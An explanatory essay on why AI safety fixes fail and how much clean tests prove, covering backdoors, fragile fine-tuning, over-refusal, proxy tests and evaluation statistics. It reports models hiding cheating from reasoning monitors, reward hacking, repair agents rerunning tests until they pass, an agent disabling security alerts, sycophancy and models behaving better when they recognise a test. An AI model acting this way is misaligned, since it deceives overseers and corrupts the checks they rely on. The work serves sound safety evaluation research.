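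The monitor in this experiment had access only to the model's reasoning, not its actions, so a broader monitor might have caught more. Still, anyone who judged the fix by the number of alarms would have thought it almost completely successful. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. Another fix in the same work went better. During training, the model discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all its tasks. The team fixed the task bugs that made them possible, and cheating dropped sharply. That fix removed the opportunity to cheat, whereas the penalty also rewarded cheating that left no trace in the reasoning.

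Researchers had already worried that safety training might teach a model when to misbehave rather than not to. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue. The behaviours could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training may have made the models better at recognising the cue instead of removing the behaviour.

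Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviours they studied, so their results could not show whether ordinary training produces anything similar. The work on conditional misalignment partly addresses this. Dubiński and colleagues chose the bad examples but did not plant a cue, and the models still misbehaved mainly in contexts that resembled those examples. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, earlier evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In some studies, the behaviour survived fine-tuning on trustworthy data. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a hidden behaviour can outlast a fix, but it does not prove that hidden behaviours usually do.

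### Damage elsewhere

The simplest way to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers is to train it to refuse more, but it then easily starts refusing harmless requests too. Liang and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can look dangerous. The language model wrongly refused 7 per cent of them before the ARES repair and 10 per cent afterwards. The increase was small because they had mixed in examples of harmless requests that the model should answer. Without those examples, it refused 19 per cent.

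That version also had the highest safety score on StrongReject, at 99 per cent against 97 for the full mixture. A developer who tested only with harmful requests would have chosen it, even though it refused nearly twice as many reasonable questions. When Liang and colleagues left out the general examples of helpful answers, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, also fell, from 56 to 51 per cent.

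Experienced researchers find it difficult to make a model safer without reducing its general ability. Chen and colleagues collected 30 proposed repairs for seven failures from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. For three of the seven, no proposed repair improved every safety benchmark without a clear loss on a test of general ability. Developers normally revise a repair after seeing results, but these researchers could not, so the study shows how often first attempts go wrong rather than how good the researchers were.

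Repairing one safety problem can worsen another. When Chen and colleagues moved on to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agent address all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best method reached 65 per cent on their combined safety measure, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. They did not measure other safety problems, so the repair could have worsened some of those undetected.

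Ordinary software has the same problem. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues (2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in several large, mature operating systems with professional maintainers. Between about 15 and 24 per cent of the sampled fixes were themselves incorrect. That figure doesn't apply to trained models, where a fix is rarely just right or wrong. The ARES repair made the model much safer but slightly too cautious, and whether that counts as a faulty fix depends on what its users need.

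### Whether a repair survives the next update

A model that behaves well after a fix will usually be trained further, either by its developer or by a customer adapting it to her business. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers, even with unlimited questions, can guarantee that the model will still behave well after the next update.

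Two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two stored numbers gives the same outputs whether those numbers are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. For an input of 1, both versions output 1. Suppose both are then trained for one step towards an output of 2 on that input, with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the penalty. The standard training method changes each stored number in proportion to the other. The first version's numbers become 1.1 and 1.1, which raises its output to 1.21, while the second version's become 10.01 and 1.1, which raises its output to about 11.

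Bakman and colleagues apply the same method to two layers of a neural network. They multiply one layer by a matrix and the next by its inverse, so the two changes cancel and every answer stays the same. With the right matrix, a single training step can produce a forbidden answer of their choice, even if the training examples are unrelated to it. A wider layer allows more forbidden answers, up to *h* − 1 for a layer with *h* units, according to a short version of the paper.

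They then used a different method to build such models in practice. They trained two small language models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral, to behave well at first but badly after one more training step on 32 harmless examples. The table gives the results for Llama on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

| Data used for the one-step update | Safe answers, ordinary model | Safe answers, model built to be fragile |
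|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The same 32 general instructions as in training | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Instructions from a different collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Before the update, a tester would have had little reason to prefer the ordinary model to the fragile one. The fragile model also began to give false answers to trivia questions after the update and to reveal information that earlier training had suppressed.

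But Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail in this way. They do not claim that such extreme fragility commonly arises in normal training, and the ordinary models in their experiment hardly changed. The effect also depended on the size of the update. With a training step one-tenth as large, they could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed after it. They think milder versions may occur naturally, such as a model that deteriorates over many harmless updates, and they cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

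The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that fragility is likely. A developer can still test the model again after an update, when the bad answers will be detectable. The danger is greatest when a customer updates the model and assumes that the developer's earlier tests still apply. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

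### Checks after a fix

The shop's developer can tell the four outcomes apart by testing more than the courier request. She should start with variants she did not use in training, in which the caller claims to be a florist, a relative or a police officer. It helps if a colleague who hasn't seen the 500 examples writes them. If the chatbot refuses couriers but helps florists, she has suppressed only one form of the failure and needs more varied training examples, or a control outside the model that releases addresses only to the account holder.

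If the variants pass, she should try the same requests in other contexts, such as a long conversation, an uploaded document or a task in which the chatbot writes to the order system. If she knows which training data caused the failure, she should include contexts that resemble that data. She also needs a way to detect failures that was not used in training the fix. If she penalised the chatbot whenever its written reasoning mentioned giving out an address, she can learn very little from a fall in such mentions and should search the messages and order summaries for actual addresses. She should run the same tests on the old version to distinguish failures that were already there from those that have moved, which will be more common in the new version.

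To find damage elsewhere, she reruns the collection of old failures and harmless requests that Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping. It should include requests similar to the one she fixed, such as a customer asking for her own address, because excessive refusals are most likely there. Repeating each request matters when failures are rare. If a model misbehaves at the 0.41 per cent rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured, a set of 100 answers will contain no failures about two times in three.

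Finally, she can copy the chatbot, train the copy a little further on harmless data, and repeat all these tests on it. If a failure comes back, the fix had only suppressed it, even if every variant passed before. One trial update is not enough, since training on mathematics problems alone would have revealed almost nothing about the fragile Llama model. She should try several kinds of data, starting with whatever she or her customers plan to use next.

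## How much does a test with no failures show?

Suppose a developer has tested a model 100 times and found no failures. She wants to know how often it might still misbehave.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the failure rate, meaning the probability that a single test produces a failure. If *n* tests are independent, the probability that they all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find out how high *p* could be, the developer looks for the rate at which a clean result would have been surprising. By convention, that means a result with a probability of only 5 per cent:

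(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes n tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3 per cent after 100 tests and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000.

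If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in 20 tests of *n* cases would show no failures. This does not mean the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 3/*n*, because that probability would also depend on what the developer believed beforehand. The bound applies only to the version tested and to situations like those in the test.

The rule entered the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. It became better known through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* says surgeons needed the reminder because some were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly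 anyone looked for harm. If a drug trial reports no liver damage because nobody took blood samples, the number of patients hardly matters.

The upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Suppose a developer's old filter let through 1 per cent of harmful requests in a large test. She adds a rule that blocks more requests, and the new filter stops all 100 harmful requests she tries. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per cent. If she treated that as the new filter's failure rate, she would go back to the old filter, although the new one blocks everything the old one did. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. It recommends starting from all the available information, which here includes how she built the filter.

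### Common failures and rare ones

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety tests. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary. It is useful because it works out what the old formulas imply for the tests that AI developers run.

One of these is AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests that Bakman and colleagues used on their fragile models. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the same test 59.4 per cent of the time.

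The table gives Kaur's figures for four failure rates, assuming independent prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Testing for a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur examined eight widely used test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. Seven of the eight are big enough to test for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none is big enough for 1 in 1,000.

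Showing that a fix has helped takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one version. Suppose a developer believes further training has cut harmful answers from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. She would need about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With AdvBench, her chance of detecting it would be 22.6 per cent.

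A bound alone does not decide whether to release a model. For that she wants to know how far a clean result should shift her belief that the model is unsafe, which requires a likelihood ratio. The simplest model of a test assumed that a sound system never fails. Real chatbots all give a bad answer now and then, so Kaur compares an unsafe system with an acceptable one that also fails sometimes. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one run of the test procedure produces a harmful output if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the same probability if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for *n* independent runs without a harmful output is

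[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

If *q*₀ is zero and there is one run, this reduces to the earlier ratio of 1 minus the detection rate.

Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, and an acceptable model to one in 200. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is 0.073 times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one. This likelihood ratio would lower a 50 per cent probability that the model is unsafe to about 7 per cent. If both rates were ten times lower, the ratio would be 0.77 and the probability would fall only to about 44 per cent. With rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it would fall only to 49.9 per cent.

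Kaur therefore disagrees both with developers who present a clean benchmark as evidence against rare catastrophes and with critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is strong evidence that a failure is not common, but very little evidence against a rare catastrophe.

Kaur finds that when failures are fairly common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts and an acceptable one to 1 in 200, a test of 520 prompts would produce about five harmful answers from the unsafe model and two or three from the acceptable one. One harmful answer is fewer than expected from either model, so even that result is evidence of safety, and it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about seven. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety and cuts the odds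 by a factor of about 14.

When failures are rare, a single harmful answer is much stronger evidence than a clean result. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 200,000, one harmful answer in a test of 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result lowers them by less than 0.3 per cent. A harmful answer should also make the developer suspect that the true rate is much higher than both, because at either rate the test had at most about a half per cent chance of producing one.

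Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. If the budget is 100,000 independent prompts and the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe rate, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe once the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, since the rates for the worst dangers are disputed and mostly unmeasured. If a danger is that rare, Kaur advises looking for another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

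The developer can sometimes get around this limit by counting milder failures too. If her scorer also flags borderline answers, the rate it measures goes up, and a test of feasible size may be enough to estimate it. She then has to argue that as borderline answers become rarer, seriously harmful ones do too.

### What an unsuccessful attack shows

The formula also applies to red-teaming if each run is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would have to start again with a different person, or at least with no memory of the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

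Suppose two red teams test whether a bank's chatbot will reveal one customer's balance to another. The first team counts only a revealed balance as a success. The second counts any breach of the bank's instructions, including an unwanted joke or an opinion about a rival bank. Both teams succeed 90 per cent of the time against chatbots that are unsafe with balances. Against acceptable chatbots, the first team succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The second succeeds 85 per cent of the time, because testers can get almost any chatbot to make an unwanted joke.

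The table shows what the bank learns when a red team fails. Kaur chose the rates for illustration and did not measure them on real teams. One bit of evidence halves or doubles the odds.

| Unsuccessful campaigns | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Likelihood ratio | Evidence | Probability of "unsafe", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
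| 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.92 bits | 12% |

Five failures by the second team give slightly less evidence than one failure by the first. If *q*₀ were also 0.90, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the bank would learn nothing however many campaigns it paid for.

Developers and red teams often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. Two teams with the same success rate against unsafe systems (*q*₁) can produce results that differ greatly in how much they show, because their success rates against safe systems (*q*₀) may differ. The difference is even larger when an attack succeeds, since the likelihood ratio is then *q*₁/*q*₀. A success raises the probability of "unsafe" from 50 to 90 per cent for a team whose *q*₁ is nine times its *q*₀, but only to about 51 per cent for a team whose two rates are nearly equal.

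A skilled and well-aimed red team can therefore save a lot of testing. A developer would need about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list to get 3.17 bits, if the two rates being compared were 1 harmful answer in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. But she can claim 3.17 bits from the red team only if she knows both *q*₁ and *q*₀. She can estimate *q*₁ by trying the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur regards *q*₀ as harder to estimate, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If the developer can show only that *q*₀ is below some figure, she can put that figure in the formula and get a cautious answer.

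### Related prompts

The sample sizes so far assume that every prompt is an independent trial. But benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing a name or rephrasing a sentence. If a model refuses one of these prompts, it will probably refuse the others, so the later ones add less information than independent prompts would.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be about as informative. If the prompts come in families of *m* on average, it is

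*n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if every member of a family gives the same result. With 520 prompts in families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample is about 153, and the rule of three gives a bound of around 2 per cent instead of 0.57. If ρ were 1, the sample would shrink to about 21, one for each family. Kaur treats the formula as an approximation and recommends a statistical model built for correlated data when the correlation is substantial.

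The developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because ρ describes how failures cluster. They have to estimate it from a version of the model that did fail, or assume a cautious value.

Kaur gives a published example in which the unit of counting was unclear. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led Claude 2, one of its earlier models, to give a response judged more harmful than a fixed reference answer. That gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that cause trouble. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. Users would care about the share of responses that are harmful, which nobody can work out from the published figures.

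In a preliminary review of nine such public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the documents included the information needed to correct for related prompts. Developers already have the numbers of failures and tests when they finish testing, so they could publish them with almost no extra work.

### The cost of a mistake

The amount of evidence a developer needs before releasing a system depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would do *L* times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Releasing then has lower expected harm than delaying only if the odds that the system is unsafe are below 1 to *L*.

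In Kaur's example *L* is 100 and the regulator starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, so the test has to cut those odds by a factor of 100. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe rate, this takes 915 prompts without a failure when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. A regulator who started with a 10 per cent probability that the system was unsafe would need only 478 prompts for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100.

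The choice of acceptable rate has a limited effect on the number of prompts needed. If an acceptable system never failed, the regulator would need 4,603 prompts instead of 9,204. The stakes also matter less than the rarity of the failure. If an unsafe release were a thousand times worse relative to a delay, making it 100,000 times as bad, the regulator would need about two and a half times as many prompts, or about 23,000 at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the failure were a thousand times rarer, the regulator would need about a thousand times as many.

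The most serious failures often have to be very rare before anyone would accept the system.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The one-in-a-billion limit for an airliner's flight-control software is less excessive than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

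They asked what an observer should conclude after software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, in conditions like those of real use. They began with an observer who has no useful prior belief and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. For her, the probability that the software will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. So after a thousand hours without a failure, she has even odds of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, she would first have to watch the software run without one for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

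Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such an observer is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a program was made. So they also considered an observer with prior beliefs who sees 1,000 hours without a failure and then gives the software even odds of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, she must have given it a 46 per cent chance of lasting that long before the test began. The advice to use all the available information still holds, but nearly all of her confidence here comes from her prior beliefs rather than the test, so she would need good reasons for those beliefs.

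A developer might offer her past record as a reason for confidence in a new system. If she knows nothing else about her method and it has produced *n* acceptable systems out of *n*, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will be acceptable. After five successes that is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The formula treats the systems as alike, which favours the developer. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, allowed each product to have its own reliability and found that even a perfect record for earlier products improved confidence in a new one only modestly. Developers may have plenty of data on a few products, but they need many products to learn how much reliability varies between them.

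Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that software meets that limit takes 30 billion hours of testing without a failure. One copy running day and night would need 3.4 million years, and ten thousand copies would need 342 years. Butler and Finelli also arrived at 342 years, but for a different test, which ends at the third failure.

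They noted an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely. If a tester can run each input quickly, she can compress years of use into a much shorter test. For a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, they calculated that showing the same reliability would take 1.32 years of testing. They set such systems aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. Some AI systems fit the exception better than flight-control software does. For example, a model that reviews one contract a day for a law firm could read thousands of test contracts in an afternoon.

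In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier argument and thought its basic message still held. They said the limit on what can be tested depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, and they rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, of one fixed reliability figure beyond which nobody can test. Cheaper computers had moved the limit by making much longer tests possible. In a very long test, though, doubts about the testing equipment begin to matter more than the number of trials. They mention in particular the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each output is correct.

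A chatbot developer who wants to exceed Kaur's 100,000 prompts can generate 300,000 independent ones by machine, but she will need another model to grade the answers. If that grader misses half of all harmful answers at random, a clean result bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and she can compensate by doubling the number of prompts. But if it misses every harmful answer in Welsh, a clean result gives her no bound on the rate of harmful answers in Welsh, however many prompts she adds.

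## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

If a test measures the wrong thing, a larger sample only measures it more precisely. Most safety tests carry this risk because they are proxy tests, which measure something convenient in place of the behaviour the developer cares about. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company relies on proxies because it cannot put a model in every situation the model might meet.

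A proxy test can mislead because its inputs differ from real ones or because its score measures the wrong thing. It can also become misleading over time, as developers reuse it or models learn to recognise it.

### Test inputs that differ from real ones

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, measuring similarity in wording and, with a neural network, similarity in meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries, about a third as much. By a separate measure of distance, the two benchmarks were roughly as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both does not make up for the mismatch.

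A list of harmful requests is unlikely to resemble ordinary conversation, since most people ask chatbots about recipes and homework. Kaur acknowledges that the real queries represent ordinary use, and that the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers type, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one matters more than making the existing benchmarks bigger.

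Kaur also argues, on logical grounds alone, that a clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless the developer assumes something about how the test inputs relate to the inputs in use. The failures may all lie in a group of inputs that hardly ever occurs in the test but occurs constantly in use.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how wrong a tester can be in this situation. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers test mostly in good weather and then sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose there are two models, one safe and one that behaves identically except when its input contains some trigger, such as snow. For at least one of the two, the tester's estimate of the risk in real use will have an average error of at least

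(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

Here *m* is the number of tests, ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and δ is the share of real inputs that contain it. *L* is the extra harm the unsafe model does when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose it snows on one test drive in 10,000 but on half of the buyer's drives, and the unsafe car makes a dangerous mistake every time it snows. For the buyer, the true rate of dangerous mistakes is then 0 with the safe car and 0.5 with the unsafe one. In 1,000 test drives, there is a 90 per cent chance that the tester never sees snow and both cars produce the same results. Any rate she then estimates must be off by at least 0.25 for one of the cars. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.905, the chance of no snow, gives an average error of at least 0.226 for one of the cars. Srivastava's formula gives a weaker bound of 0.113 because its proof is more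 conservative than necessary.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The unsafe model must behave exactly like the safe one whenever the trigger is absent, and the tester must see only outputs, draw her tests at random and know nothing about the conditions of real use. A tester who knows the car will be sold somewhere snowy can test it in snow.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose their own inputs. If triggers are scattered randomly among all possible inputs, no search strategy finds them faster than guessing. But such triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in tests, so they do little harm. To get a trigger that is common in use but practically impossible for testers to find, Srivastava assumes that someone in the deployment environment holds a cryptographic secret that the tester lacks. A saboteur might hold such a secret, but natural changes in conditions, such as the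 weather, don't depend on one. Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces models with such triggers. The models that misbehaved mainly when told to format answers like code show that training can tie bad behaviour to a context, but they still misbehaved occasionally in other contexts.

A developer who knows something about real use can limit the error in her test results. Suppose the share of her tests that comes from every possible group of inputs is within 5 percentage points of that group's share of real use. Another of Srivastava's results shows that the mismatch can then change the measured failure rate by at most 5 percentage points. That bound is tight enough for a failure that affects a third of users, but not for one that affects one user in a thousand.

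Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, a second model imitates the tools' responses. This covers situations that test writers are unlikely to think of. For example, a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. But recorded conversations show only how people used earlier models. Internal records also reflect the work of OpenAI's own researchers, so the company warns that its findings may not apply to other users.

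### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Even a test built entirely from real conversations needs a rule for deciding which answers are good. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that its safety claims depend heavily on such rules. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on tests that somebody built.

Many tests count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on such a test but turn away people who need sympathy and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with someone in crisis "is, itself, a failure". Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and the ARES repair showed why both measurements are needed. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*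 also advises researchers to measure both and asks them to state precisely what counts as a pass.

Single questions are also a poor proxy for real conversations. In an Anthropic example described by Business Standard, each question sounds innocent, but together they reveal a plan to cheat lonely people out of money. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and fails the tested model if any of its answers in the conversation is inappropriate. This is much stricter than judging a single answer, since a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of a bad answer at each turn would fail about 18 per cent of ten-turn conversations. A user who deliberately led the model towards a bad answer would presumably raise that figure.

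The grader can also reward the wrong feature of an answer. Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's answers, and the judge may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful information follows. Anthropic advises checking these judges' ratings against those of human experts.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. It began to withdraw the update within days. By the company's account, its automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before deciding on the release. People tend to like flattery, so user approval was a particularly bad way to detect the problem, and a larger trial would probably have given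 the same result with more confidence. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic.

Tests of computer code can have the same problem. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven AI agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They confirmed 170 cases, out of 1,030 usable results, in which the code passed the available tests but still had a security weakness. In 82 of these, the agent had left out a protection that the task called for, sometimes after cosmetic changes such as renaming variables. In 36 it had added a protection that was too weak, and in 52 it had introduced a new weakness.

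In one case the agent kept the operation that made the program vulnerable. The code passed its tests because they contained only harmless inputs, which it handled correctly. Some of the systems also had a reviewer, a second copy of the model that checked the first one's work, but the reviewers let many of these weaknesses through. One checked that a program did everything the task required, but not whether it was secure, and approved it.

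Bai and colleagues showed that such failures happen and what they look like, but not how often a current coding agent produces them. Their results do not mean that one AI repair in six has a hidden weakness, because the researchers chose many of their tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen. They also inspected by hand only the 252 results that automated security checks had flagged, so they may have missed other weaknesses.

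A faulty score does more damage in training, because the model learns from it. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and reviewed them. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use had loopholes, broken parts or wrong settings. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks where it could cheat. In simulations, the model later attacked other systems and altered its own reward. It had not behaved comparably before this training.

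### Tests that developers use again and again

A test that starts out as a good proxy can become a bad one through repeated use. Suppose a bad fix has a 10 per cent chance of passing a developer's test by luck. If she tries 20 bad fixes, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one passes.

To judge how much to trust a fix that has passed its tests, a developer needs to know what share of her fixes are good. Suppose 10 per cent are good, good fixes always pass, and bad fixes pass by luck 10 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 fixes, all 100 good ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 bad ones. A fix that has passed is good with probability 100/190, or about 53 per cent. This probability is the same whether she tried two fixes or 200 before this one, as long as every fix has the same 10 per cent chance of being good.

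Passing a test is weaker evidence that a fix is good when bad fixes pass more often, and reusing the test can raise that rate. A bad fix that trains the model on the test questions may teach it only those answers. Suppose half of 900 bad fixes now pass, along with all 100 good ones. Then 550 fixes pass, and each has an 18 per cent chance of being good.

Rerunning the test on an unchanged fix until it passes is worse still if the results vary by chance. A bad fix with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each run has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 runs. If the fix had a 10 per cent probability of being good before testing, at least one pass in those 20 runs raises that only to 11 per cent. Some of Chen and colleagues' repair agents cheated by rerunning tests like this.

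A held-out test, which the developer never uses to make or choose fixes, can restore some confidence. The table shows what happens if a fix that has passed the old test also passes a fresh one. It assumes that good fixes always pass the fresh test and that bad ones have an independent 10 per cent chance of passing.

| How the developer used the old test | Bad fixes that pass it | Probability that a passing fix is good | After it also passes a fresh test |
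|---|---|---|---|
| Once for each fix | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| Trained on its questions | 50% | 18% | 69% |
| Up to 20 runs for each fix | 88% | 11% | 56% |

Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. If the developer keeps making new fixes and running them on the same fresh test, then after 20 bad fixes the chance that at least one has passed by luck is 88 per cent, the same as before. The test becomes unreliable sooner if she learns more from each attempt. From a bare "fail" she learns only to try something else, but with a list of the questions that went wrong she can train on exactly those questions, so a single look can spoil the test. Because she also needs that list to understand the failure, she can keep one set of questions for diagnosis and another for the final decision, and replace the second set once its results have influenced a fix.

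Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such collections and control who can see them. Developers should also announce in advance which failures they will test for and what result would stop a release, so that they cannot choose a convenient standard afterwards. A public benchmark offers neither protection, and its questions can accidentally end up in a model's training data, so the model may recognise them.

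Secret test questions can still be very similar to the ones developers have used openly. If a developer writes 1,000 prompts from 20 templates and hides half of them, a model that has learned the templates will do well on both halves. Kaur therefore suggests also reporting how often a model resists types of attack that its developers did not use, and how much lower that rate is than its rate for familiar types.

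OpenAI often turns a newly discovered failure into a fixed test and runs it on later models. If the company also trains against these failures, better scores over several generations may largely reflect that training, and they are weaker evidence of progress on failures that never became tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A person taking a driving test checks the mirrors more often than usual, so the examiner may overestimate how carefully that person normally drives. Testers would make the same mistake on a larger scale with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

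Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company admits that its methods for measuring this are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than it can detect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists that possibility among the limitations of its case that the risk from its models is low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report. They could therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning but not measure how often the models recognised a test.

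The most direct measurement compares similar situations in tests and in real use. OpenAI did this for models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test and its scoring as well as the task. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better when they thought someone was checking.
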